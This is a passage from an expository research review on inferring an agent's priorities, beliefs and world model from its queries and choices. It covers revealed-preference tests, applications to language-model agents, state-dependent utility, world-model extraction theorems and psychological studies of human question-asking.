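They approximate the distribution with a random walk over a grid of possible weights, which visits the more probable weights more often. At each step, the program must recompute how an agent with those weights would search, which can take a lot of computation. The method can recover only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving the agent's choice consistency leaves the probability of every choice the same. It can therefore show that an agent minds one error three times as much as another, but not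 how much it minds either in absolute terms.

### Three simulated agents

Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated agents. In the first experiment, a doctor used a single type of test to check for conditions that could complicate surgery. The weight was 0.75 for missing such a condition and 0.25 for wrongly reporting one. A doctor with these weights who had to decide at once would clear a patient only if at least 75% sure that the patient had no such condition. The observer had to infer the weights from 300 cases, and the most probable weights matched the true ones.

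In the second experiment, a hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The researchers represented this bias as a lower cost weight on the favoured test. From 300 cases at this hospital and 1,000 from the rest of its network, the method found unequal cost weights at the hospital and roughly equal ones elsewhere. This would reveal that a hospital favours a test but not why, since either a payment for each use of the test or a doctor's familiarity with it could produce the same weights.

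In the third test, the observer deliberately assumed the wrong decision rule. The simulated agent was greedy and had a lower threshold for deciding on one disease than on the other. The observer interpreted 300 of its cases as if the agent were optimal, and concluded that it put more weight on correctly diagnosing the disease with the lower threshold. The agent had no such weights, but the researchers regard them as a description of what it in effect prioritises, which lets an observer compare agents that decide in different ways. They accept that the description becomes meaningless if the agent's behaviour is too far from optimal, for example if it chooses at random. A later section covers errors caused by assuming optimality.

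In all of these experiments, the observer knew the agent's prior for each case, the accuracy of each test and the risk of complications. The priors also varied widely from case to case, and the researchers warn that a single fixed prior might not provide enough variation to estimate the weights.

This requirement is hard to meet. For real patients, the researchers suggest taking priors from existing risk models, which estimate a person's chance of lung or breast cancer from factors such as age, smoking and family history. But these models estimate what a doctor should believe, which may differ from what the doctor does believe. If a doctor thinks cancer is more likely than the model estimates and orders extra tests as a result, an observer could wrongly attribute those tests to a greater fear of missing it. The next section examines this confusion.

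### Testing whether any priorities fit

Jarrett and van der Schaar start by assuming that the agent follows a particular rule. Economists can first test whether an agent's choices are consistent with any priorities at all. In the classic case, a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, so she presumably values the first at least as much as the second. If she later buys the second basket when the first would have been cheaper, no stable set of tastes can explain both purchases, assuming she always prefers more to less.

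*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* sets out the general result, Afriat's theorem of 1967. The theorem states that a consistent set of tastes can explain a collection of purchases if and only if the purchases contain no contradictory cycle of this kind, however long.

In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved a counterpart for agents that also choose how much to find out. They used a model called rational inattention, which originated with the economist Christopher Sims. In this model, an agent acquires more information only when the expected improvement in its decisions justifies the effort or resources required. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) applies the theorem to agents that gather evidence step by step and choose when to stop.

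In this approach, the analyst observes only the true state of the world and the agent's final action, over many cases. The analyst does not have to know which queries the agent made, what answers it received or how reliable they were. But the cases have to come from at least two environments that differ in how bad mistakes are for the agent, and not in its sources of information or the resources needed to use them. The analyst also has to know the prior, which is the same in every environment.

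Let s(x, a) be the cost to the agent of taking action a when the true state is x. These costs are what the analyst wants to find. Let p(x | a) be the share of the cases with action a in which the true state turned out to be x. The first condition, "no improving action switches", applies within each environment. For every action a that the agent took and every alternative b,

Σ p(x | a) × [s(x, a) − s(x, b)] ≤ 0

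where the sum runs over the possible states. In words, the agent could not have done better on average by replacing one action with another throughout. Suppose that an agent rolled back an update in 100 cases and that the update was really at fault in 70 of them, while in the other 30 the database was overloaded. Its choice makes sense only if 30 needless rollbacks cost it no more than 70 missed faulty updates would have. A needless rollback must therefore cost at most 7/3 as much as a missed faulty update.

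The second condition, "no improving action cycles", compares environments. It requires that the agent could not have lowered its total losses by swapping its searches around, so that it investigated one environment in the way it actually investigated another. In a simple case with two environments, let e₁ and e₂ be the agent's error rates and L₁ and L₂ the cost of a mistake in each. The condition is then

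e₁L₁ + e₂L₂ ≤ e₂L₁ + e₁L₂

A swap leaves the total amount of searching unchanged, so the terms for searching cancel and the inequality simplifies to (e₁ − e₂)(L₁ − L₂) ≤ 0. If the agent makes fewer mistakes in the second environment, then mistakes must matter at least as much there as in the first. With more than two environments, the corresponding inequality must hold for every cycle of swaps.

The two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient. If some costs satisfy all the inequalities, the agent behaves as if it had those costs and chose its searches sensibly. If no costs do, no priorities of this form can explain its behaviour.

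"Sensibly" has a limited meaning here. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that an analyst can compare the agent's search in one environment only with its searches in the others. The test would not detect any better way to search that the agent never used.

### Why the answer is a set of costs

The inequalities usually allow many different costs. In an invented example, an agent makes repeated checks to decide which of two equally likely causes is behind a fault. Each check costs one unit, and the two possible mistakes are equally costly. In this version of the problem, the analyst also knows the agent's average number of checks in each environment. In each environment, the agent's error rate times the cost of a mistake, plus its average number of checks, must be no higher than if it had used its search from any other environment.

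| Environment | Error rate | Average number of checks | Cost of a mistake, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | 20% | 3 | at most 50 |
| Office server | 10% | 8 | between 50 and 160 |
| Payment server | 5% | 16 | at least 160 |

The upper limit for the office server comes from the agent's search on the payment server. If avoiding a mistake on the office server were worth more than 160 checks, the agent would have done better to search there as thoroughly as it did on the payment server. Without data from the payment server, the office server would have no upper limit. If the analyst had data from only one server, any positive value would fit.

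More cases from the same three servers would make the error rates more precise, but even unlimited data from them would leave a range of possible penalties for mistakes on each server. Only new environments can narrow those ranges. An agent would fail the test if it made more checks on one server than on another and still had a higher error rate there, because no penalty for mistakes could justify the extra checks.

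Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried this version of the method on simulated agents. In the first trial, the agent chose between two hypotheses in three environments, where the penalty for a mistake was between 2 and 6 times the penalty for one observation. With 100,000 simulated cases, the true penalties fell within the set the method produced, but all the others in that set explained the data equally well.

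Analysts often need a single estimate, so the researchers also developed a method for selecting one. Roughly, it chooses the costs that satisfy the inequalities by the widest total margin, with a penalty for large costs. They tested it with 100 simulated environments, four hypotheses and 10 million cases per environment. The error in the estimated costs was as low as 4.2% of the size of the true costs, which they report as an accuracy of up to 95%.

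That figure is a best case. The true costs all lay between 4 and 10, so guessing 7 for each would have given an error of about 24%. The method did much better, but its error depended on how heavily it penalised large costs. The researchers tried a range of penalties and reported the lowest error, which they could identify only because they knew the true costs. An analyst studying a real agent could not choose the penalty this way, and would rarely have 100 environments or millions of cases.

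Inverse active sensing can work with a few hundred query logs from one setting, but the observer has to know how reliable each query is and which rules the agent might be following. Revealed preference requires neither, but it needs the true answer in every case and enough cases to estimate error rates in several environments. Both approaches require the observer to know the agent's prior.

### An application to language models

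In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied the economists' test to language models and concluded that agents built on these models behave as rationally inattentive decision-makers. They were motivated partly by an analogy between rational inattention and self-attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight some parts of its input more than others.

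The first example is an agent based on Meta's LLaMA model that rated hate speech from 0 (not hateful) to 5 (most severe). The comments came from social media, and existing ratings from human annotators served as the true states. The language model answered a fixed set of yes/no questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or promoted violence. A separate statistical component then turned the answers into a rating.

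The researchers used 200 pairs of true and assigned ratings to reconstruct how much the agent valued each possible rating in each state. They again chose the values that satisfied the inequalities by the widest margin. These values were higher for correct ratings than for incorrect ones, and highest for correctly identifying the most severe hate speech.

These values are hard to interpret as the language model's own priorities. The researchers had built penalties for wrong ratings into the statistical component, so the values may partly reflect their own design. There were also only 200 pairs for 36 possible combinations of true and assigned ratings, or fewer than six per combination on average, whereas the theory assumes that the analyst knows the exact probabilities.

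In a second example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read Amazon product reviews. For each review, it reported whether the reviewer would recommend the product, whether they praised its durability and whether it met their expectations. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers counted as one action. The true state was whether the product was good or bad, judged by its average rating from at least 1,000 customers. The researchers grouped the reviews by star rating and treated each group as a separate environment. In the one-star environment, the reconstructed values hardly differed between good and bad products, and the difference grew as the star rating rose.

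Star ratings are a poor substitute for the environments in the theory, which are supposed to differ only in how bad a mistake is. Five-star reviews contain different text from one-star reviews, and more of them presumably concern good products, so the evidence and the prior both differ. Nothing in the setup made a mistake worse for the model when it read a five-star review.

Passing the test is also weak evidence on its own. An agent that placed the same value on every action in every state would satisfy all the inequalities whatever it did. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that such trivial values can pass, so they look for the values that pass by the widest margin.

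Neither agent chose its own information, which is the most important limitation for the study of queries. The researchers supplied the text and wrote the questions, and the agents only classified what they received. They could not ask for another comment, look up a product or decide that they had read enough, so the "information cost" that the method reconstructs does not measure how reluctant they were to search.

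A researcher could apply the same method to an agent that does search. They could give it the same mix of server faults under several penalties for a wrong repair, let it decide how long to investigate, and record its error rate and number of queries under each penalty. The set of possible repairs would have to be small, since Jain and Krishnamurthy found that the calculations become infeasible when there are many states and actions. They recommend the method for agents that have few of either but work in tens of environments.

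## When beliefs and priorities cannot be told apart

In each inference so far, the observer already knew either the agent's priorities or its beliefs and worked out the other. An observer of a real agent may know neither. Different combinations of beliefs and priorities can then lead to exactly the same choices, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer has an unlimited log of its queries.

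### How probability and loss merge

Suppose a machine is either faulty or healthy, and an agent has to decide whether to repair it. It can miss a fault, or it can raise a false alarm by repairing a healthy machine. Compare two agents:

- The cautious agent gives a fault odds of 1 to 7, a probability of 1/8. It counts a missed fault as seven hours lost and a false alarm as one.
- The undecided agent gives a fault even odds and counts either mistake as one hour lost.

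Whatever tests an agent runs and however it acts on the results, it will miss some share of the faulty machines (its miss rate) and repair some share of the healthy ones (its false-alarm rate). Its expected loss is

P(fault) × (loss from a miss) × (miss rate) + P(healthy) × (loss from a false alarm) × (false-alarm rate)

The two error rates depend only on the tests and on how the agent acts on their results. The agent's beliefs and priorities matter only through two products, each a probability times a loss. For the cautious agent, these are 1/8 × 7 hours and 7/8 × 1 hour, both equal to 52.5 minutes. For the undecided agent, both are 30 minutes.

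Suppose the agents can choose between two scans. A broad scan flags 95% of faulty machines but also 40% of healthy ones. A narrow scan flags 60% of faulty machines and only 5% of healthy ones. With no scan, an agent must treat every machine alike, so one error rate is 100% and the other is zero. If it acts on the result of either scan, the two rates add up to 45%. Either scan therefore saves the cautious agent 55% of 52.5 minutes, or about 29 minutes, and saves the undecided agent 55% of 30 minutes, or 16.5 minutes. Both agents are indifferent between these scans, and both would prefer any scan whose error rates had a lower sum. The cautious agent always saves 1.75 times as much, but this doesn't change how the scans rank. If the agents choose by the softmax rule, a higher choice consistency in the undecided agent hides even this difference.

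Further test results do not help the observer tell the two agents apart. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies both agents' odds of a fault by the same factor, so their products change in the same proportions. After any series of free tests, the agents still agree about which test to run next and whether to repair the machine.

The same ambiguity applied to the agent with the failed server, which checked the login records first either because it thought an intrusion likely or because it feared missing one. This ambiguity affects agents that choose queries by their value for a decision. An agent that wants only information ignores losses, so its choices can reveal its prior. With even odds, it would expect 0.28 bits from either scan. With odds of 1 to 7, it would expect 0.15 bits from the narrow scan and 0.11 from the broad one, so it would prefer the narrow one. But the observer would first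 have to know that the agent wanted only information.

### What can separate them

If a scan takes 20 minutes, the cautious agent will run it to save 29 minutes, but the undecided agent will not run it to save 16.5. An observer who knows what a minute is worth to the agent can measure both products by varying the scans and how long they take.

That still leaves two measurements and three unknowns: one probability and two losses. An agent that gave the fault a probability of 1/2 and counted either mistake as 105 minutes would also have two products of 52.5 minutes. So would an agent that gave the fault a probability of 1/4 and counted a miss as 210 minutes and a false alarm as 70. The observer can work out all three unknowns only by also knowing one of the losses. If a false alarm is known to waste an hour, the agent must think the machine is 7/8 likely to be healthy and count a miss as seven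 hours.

From here on, let the undecided agent count either mistake as a loss of an hour and three-quarters, so that every test is worth the same number of minutes to both agents. An observer who can change the stakes can still distinguish them. Suppose that missing a fault now carries an extra penalty of one hour. This adds 7.5 minutes to the cautious agent's product for a miss and 30 minutes to the undecided agent's, because each weights the extra hour by its own probability of a fault. The narrow scan is now worth 26 minutes to the cautious agent and 17 to the undecided one. Because the scan takes 20 minutes, the undecided agent would rather repair the machine at once. The observer has to add a known amount to the loss from a miss rather than multiply it, since doubling that loss would double the product for both agents and leave them indistinguishable.

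We can tell the agents apart without changing the stakes by observing a sequence of queries that take time. Suppose both have run the broad scan, it has flagged the machine, and a perfect check takes 40 minutes. The check is worth 45 minutes to the cautious agent and 31 to the undecided agent, so only the cautious agent runs it.

| What the agent is considering | Saving for the cautious agent | Saving for the undecided agent |
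|---|---|---|
| Either scan on its own | 29 min | 29 min |
| Narrow scan, with an hour added to the loss from a miss | 26 min | 17 min |
| Perfect check, after the broad scan flags the machine | 45 min | 31 min |

The last row is easier to understand by looking at what the agents expect before the scan. Both agree that checking every flagged machine would prevent false alarms worth 21 minutes on average, but they disagree about how often they will have to check. The cautious agent expects a flag 47% of the time, so it expects to spend 19 minutes on checks. The undecided agent expects a flag 68% of the time, so it expects to spend 27. This expected time depends on the agent's probability and not on its losses from mistakes, so it reveals the probability.

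This works only if a minute's delay does the agent the same harm whether or not the machine is faulty. That might not be true if the fault were an intruder, who can do more damage the longer the agent spends looking. An undecided agent would again match the cautious one in every choice if a minute's delay did it a quarter as much harm on a faulty machine and 1.75 times as much on a healthy one. The observer therefore has to find, or assume, some harm that does not depend on the state of the world.

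These methods also assume that the agent is not trying to mislead anyone. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2020) proves that an agent can hide what it is looking for from someone who sees only its queries, though this takes more queries.

### State-dependent utility

Economists have known about this confusion since the early days of decision theory. They call it the problem of state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man who is paralysed by a neurological illness but may recover. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she values money equally in both cases, she must think he is 90% likely to recover. But she may value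 money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If she would value it nine times as much, her indifference implies that she thinks he is only 50% likely to recover.

Tsakas also gives the general proof. An agent's beliefs can be replaced with any others that give every state some probability, if its utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. The products of probability and utility then stay the same, and so does every choice. Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, avoided the difficulty by assuming that utilities do not depend on the state. When the economist Robert Aumann pressed him on this, he conceded that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

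In *Bayesian Identification* (2019), the economist Jay Lu proves that an analyst can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities by observing how often an agent makes each choice under two sources of information, one strictly better than the other. One source is enough if the analyst knows how the information relates to the truth. UC Irvine's outline of a talk by Lu, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), lists the two main assumptions, which are that the agent follows Bayes' rule and that new information changes its beliefs but not its tastes.

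UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* gives the example of a hiring manager who turns down minority applicants. He may believe that they are less qualified, or he may dislike working with them. If his employer introduces a job test, the results can correct a mistaken belief about their qualifications but give him no reason to dislike working with them any less. The test should therefore affect his hiring differently in the two cases.

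When the source of information is known, as with the broad scan, an observer can calculate a fault rate from the share of machines the agent repairs. If the agent repairs exactly the machines that the scan flags, and these are 47% of all machines, the scan's error rates imply a fault rate of 1 in 8. If they are 68%, the fault rate is one half. But the share flagged depends on the actual fault rate, so the calculated rate is the agent's prior only if the agent is right about how common faults are. An undecided agent would also repair 47% of machines if 1 in 8 were faulty, and an observer using this method would mistake it for the cautious agent.

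Tsakas avoids the need for many repeated choices by asking about a "proxy", something in which the agent has no stake once the main question is settled. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so she can be paid for accurate answers about it. She puts the chance that he had the drug at 80% if he recovers and 40% if he does not. These answers average to the known 50% only if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering, which implies that she gives him a 10% chance without the drug. An observer could ask a software agent similar questions, but could not get the answers from a query log.

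Other economists have looked for cases where the agent can influence the outcome, because its effort gives a further clue. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reports that researchers consider the problem solvable only in such cases, and argues that they are mistaken.

Whether an observer needs to tell beliefs from priorities depends on what the observer wants to know. As Tsakas points out, every combination of beliefs and priorities that fits the wife's choices leads to the same prediction about which insurance she will buy. The predictions differ on whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Likewise, an observer who confused the cautious agent with the undecided one could still predict which scan it would run next. But if the observer told the agent that faults were now rare, expecting it to stop scanning, the agent would carry on, because it already thought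 them rare and was scanning for fear of missing one.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Knowing the agent's beliefs does not remove all the ambiguity about its priorities. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions, or scores for each situation, would make the observed behaviour the best option. They found that many reward functions usually would, a problem they called degeneracy. They suggested choosing the one under which the observed behaviour outscored the alternatives by the most. Like the widest-margin rule in the revealed-preference work, this selects a single reward function but does not show that it is the agent's own.

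Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish three causes of the ambiguity. The first two, noted in the previous section, are that a constant reward fits any behaviour and that rescaling a reward does not change the behaviour it predicts. The third is that the observed behaviour may not include a choice on which two candidate rewards disagree. This is why the order of the queries in the failed-server log gave only a lower limit for the loss from a missed intruder.

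More of the same data would not help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that an agent's goals can remain ambiguous "even in the limit of infinite data", and that the extent of the ambiguity depends on the assumed link between goals and behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that different data can help when an agent's choices are deliberately somewhat random, as under the softmax rule. An observer can then recover the reward by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of impatience.

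### Recovering an agent's model of its world

An observer who can set an agent's goals can learn a great deal from its behaviour about what it knows. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable and general agent determines an approximate model of its environment. The model consists of transition probabilities, the chances that an action in a given situation will lead to each possible next situation.

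The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must see the current situation in full and must not choose at random. It must also accept goals such as "reach this situation, then take that action", and either-or combinations of them. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where n is called the depth and δ the failure rate.

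The procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the agent expects a restart to fix a certain fault. The agent must cause the fault and restart the machine 100 times, and its first action commits it to a bet that the restart will work either at most r times or more than r times. It succeeds if the bet is right. A good agent bets on "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. If the restart works 30% of the time, the agent should switch at around r = 30, so the switching point reveals the probability.

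For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This guarantees an estimate within 6.5 percentage points when P is 30%, the agent is perfect and the depth is 101. If the agent may fall short by half, the margin widens to 9.2 points. Greater depth can make up for any failure rate below 100%. Rare events are harder because even a perfect agent at the same depth has a margin of 1.4 points for an event with a probability of 1%, so the agent could stay within that margin without knowing that the event was possible.

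Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities, so no procedure could extract them from it. They also tested a simplified extraction procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

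The theorem's procedure recovers the real environment because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds there. Richens and colleagues add a variant that is closer to inferring beliefs. If the agent's actions are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, even if the model is wrong. Because the observer supplies the goals and a success counts the same however the agent achieves it, the confusion between belief and priority does not arise.

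*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Each goal offers only two sequences of steps, such as a restart that works r times in a row or one that fails s times in a row, and the error shrinks faster as depth increases.

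The extension to hidden situations is weaker than it sounds because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random and ignoring its observations. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

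Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent is competent at every goal. They prove that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent that ignores its history will fall short on at least one goal at some depth. They therefore test the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For transitions that pass, they guarantee a small error. But the test takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify that an agent's model is accurate but cannot reveal what a mistaken agent believes.

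These results offer little direct help in interpreting query logs. In the original theorem, the agent sees everything, so it has nothing to query, and in the extension it can succeed without looking. The procedure also requires an observer who can give the agent a long list of artificial goals, whereas a log usually covers one goal that someone else chose.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

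A complete record of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much such a record reveals. They assume the agent chooses whatever its internal model rates best, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the original environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, including how well each turned out by the agent's own standard. Something in the environment then changes, and the observer tries to rule out decisions the agent would not take.

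In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of every 100 patients, 40 naturally have a certain blood pressure. All 40 do well on treatment 1, but only 20 of them do well on treatment 0. Now a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. The data do not show how the agent expects the other 60 patients to respond once their blood pressure has changed. It might expect anywhere from none to all of them to do well on a given treatment. By the agent's estimate, treatment 1 could therefore succeed in 40 to 100 patients, and treatment 0 in 20 to 80. The agent's preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference between the two success rates, lies between −0.4 and +0.8, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the agent would choose.

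The paper's bound generalizes this calculation. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative looks better to the agent under every internal model that fits the data. Ruling out a decision is more likely to be possible when the new condition was already common. If 90 of the 100 patients had naturally had that blood pressure, and the success rates among them had been unchanged, treatment 1 would have succeeded in at least 90 patients and treatment 0 in at most 55, so the agent would have to choose treatment 1.

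If the observer tells the agent that something has changed but not how, the observer can rule out nothing from past behaviour. Uncertainty about the agent's priorities also widens the range. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well. The guaranteed lower limit on its preference for treatment 1 then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health relate, the limit drops to −1, and the behaviour is uninformative.

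This is consistent with the theorem that a general agent's behaviour determines a model of its world, because the theorem covers only the probabilities of what follows each action in the current environment. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on all of these probabilities but lead to different treatment recommendations once the second drug arrives. An observer who recovered the probabilities perfectly still could not tell which model the agent had.

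The missing knowledge is about causes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. On a server, for example, heavy load and slow responses may occur together. An agent that has learned how each action affects the pair can plan well, but to adapt when an engineer caps the load, it has to know whether the load was causing the slow responses. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. An observer can narrow the range of predictions by watching the agent in several environments, especially ones where someone has already changed some of the relevant conditions.

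## Whether people's questions follow the rational models

Most of the simulated agents in the earlier tests of inversion followed nearly the same rules the observer assumed. People are a harder test, and since the 1960s psychologists have studied how they seek information.

### Testing one's own guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people who try this task suspect something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and propose triples like 4-6-8 that fit their guess. These triples also fit the real rule, so testing them can't reveal that the guess is wrong.

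*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the task for language models, reports that six of Wason's participants got the rule right on their first announcement and that 21 found it eventually. On average, those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

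Psychologists use the term "positive test strategy" for the common approach of testing cases that should give a "yes" if one's favoured hypothesis is right. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this strategy often isn't an error. In Wason's task, a triple that fits the guess can never reveal the mistake, because the true rule is broader than the guess. But if the true rule were narrower, only a triple that fits the guess could reveal it.

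When the guess and the truth overlap only partly, the better test depends on how many cases each covers. Suppose there are 100 possible cases, the guess and the true rule each cover ten, and five fit both. A positive test, which checks a case that fits the guess, then exposes the mistake half the time, because five of those ten cases break the rule. A test of one of the other 90 cases exposes it only 5 times in 90. If the guess and the rule each covered 90 cases and shared 85, these chances would be reversed. People seem to respond to this. In a 2016 experiment by Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors, participants relied less on positive tests when the hypotheses covered more cases.

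A run of positive tests is good evidence of which hypothesis a person favours but poor evidence of how confident they are. Under a forward model based on information gain, each test would be a sign of doubt, because someone sure of the answer would expect to learn nothing from it. But a person who habitually uses positive tests may ask even when nearly certain of a "yes".

### Four cards

Wason's other famous task, from 1966, uses four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "cards with a vowel on one side have an even number on the other". Logically, they need A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Most people choose A, many choose 2, and few choose 7.

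In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the puzzle as a question about cards in general. On this account, people want to know whether the rule holds or whether letters and numbers are unrelated, and choose cards by expected information gain. Oaksford and Chater also assumed that people expect vowels and even numbers to be rare on the cards.

A version of their calculation shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose the person considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and under both, 10% of cards have a vowel and 20% have an even number. If the rule holds, every vowel is paired with an even number, so half of the even cards have a vowel on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. Turning over the 2 is therefore more informative than turning over the 7, for which the chance of finding a vowel is zero under the first hypothesis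 and a tenth under the second. The table gives the gain from each card, in bits, for this prior and two others.

| Card | Needed logically? | 10% vowels, 20% even | 20% vowels, 50% even | 80% vowels, 90% even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| K | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2 | No | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

With the first prior, the cards rank A, 2, 7, K, which matches people's preferences. With the last prior, the 7 is by far the best card and the 2 is the worst. Whether choosing A and 2 is sensible therefore depends on the assumed prior.

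The middle prior is roughly what the alphabet and the ten digits would suggest, and under it the 7 is a better choice than the 2. So the rational explanation works only if people come to the task expecting that the things rules mention are generally rare. An observer who assumed that people were seeking information would infer this expectation from the choice of A and 2. But a person who simply turned over the cards that the rule mentions would make the same choice.

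Better evidence comes from changing people's beliefs and seeing whether their choices change as the models predict. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019), a critical review of the rational models, describes a 1997 experiment in which Oaksford, Chater and others told participants that both features were common. These participants were more likely to look for cases that would break the rule, as the model predicts. The result supports the model as a description of what people choose, but Oaksford and Chater did not claim that people carry out the calculation. They suggested that innate constraints or learning might produce the same choices.

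### Inventing a question and recognising one

Wason's card task gave people a fixed set of queries to choose from, but the Battleship game that Grand and colleagues later expanded for language models began as a way to study people who have to think of their own. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered boards, each a six-by-six grid hiding three ships. For each board, participants could ask one question in ordinary English, as long as the answer was a single word or something similar, such as a number or a grid position. The rules allow about 1.6 million arrangements of ships, few enough for a computer to calculate how useful each question was.

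The researchers collected 605 usable questions and scored each by its expected information gain. They also scored each by a form of the value of information, the average number of mistakes that the answer would prevent if the player then had to colour in the rest of the board.

Participants asked sensible questions that suited their boards. Only 3% of the questions asked for something the player could already work out. When the researchers reassigned the questions to boards at random, their average information gain fell in all 100 reshuffles. But people rarely asked the best questions. The correlation between how often people asked a question and its information gain averaged only 0.16, and the correlation with the mistakes it would prevent averaged 0.04. On one board, asking for the position of the red ship's top-left tile had an information gain of 4.09 bits, while asking for the ship's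 length had a gain of 1.45 bits. Across all boards, participants asked for a ship's length 185 times and for the position of its top-left tile 28 times.

In a second experiment, 45 new participants ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings correlated at 0.89 with information gain and 0.78 with mistakes prevented. In a third experiment, 41 participants received the answer to their top-ranked question and earned money for colouring the board correctly. This time, both correlations were about 0.87. People can evidently recognise the best question even though they seldom think of it themselves.

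These correlations probably make people look somewhat better at judging questions than they are. The researchers chose each set of six questions to vary widely in quality and popularity, which makes the good ones easier to pick out, and averaging over participants removes individual errors. Still, a question's popularity among the people who invented the questions had essentially no correlation with its information gain in the same sets (−0.04), so the contrast between judging questions and inventing them is real.

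An observer can therefore learn more from a choice between listed questions than from a question typed into an empty box. If a person chooses to ask for a ship's length when the list also offers a question about its top-left tile, the choice is some evidence of what the person believes or wants. A person who typed the same question unprompted may not have thought of the better question about the tile.

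### Simple questions

Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, tried to predict which questions people would invent. They translated each question into a small computer program that takes a board and returns the answer. "How long is the blue ship?" becomes "(size Blue)", and a grammar combines such pieces into an unlimited number of other questions. The chance that someone asks question x is then

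P(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)), where E(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …

This is the softmax rule with extra terms, where each f is a feature of the question and each θ is a weight fitted to the data. Besides information gain, the features include the program's complexity and the type of answer, such as yes/no or a number. Complexity matters because the most informative questions are often absurd. For example, a player could learn the lengths of all three ships with one question by asking for the red ship's length plus ten times the blue ship's plus a hundred times the purple ship's.

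The researchers fitted the model to 15 boards at a time and used it to predict the questions for the sixteenth. They then removed one type of feature at a time. The table gives the log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the model predicts better, and the correlation between the model's ranking of questions and how often people asked them.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
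| All features | −1,400 | 0.64 |
| Without information gain | −1,465 | 0.65 |
| Without answer type | −1,419 | 0.55 |
| Without complexity | −22,993 | −0.36 |

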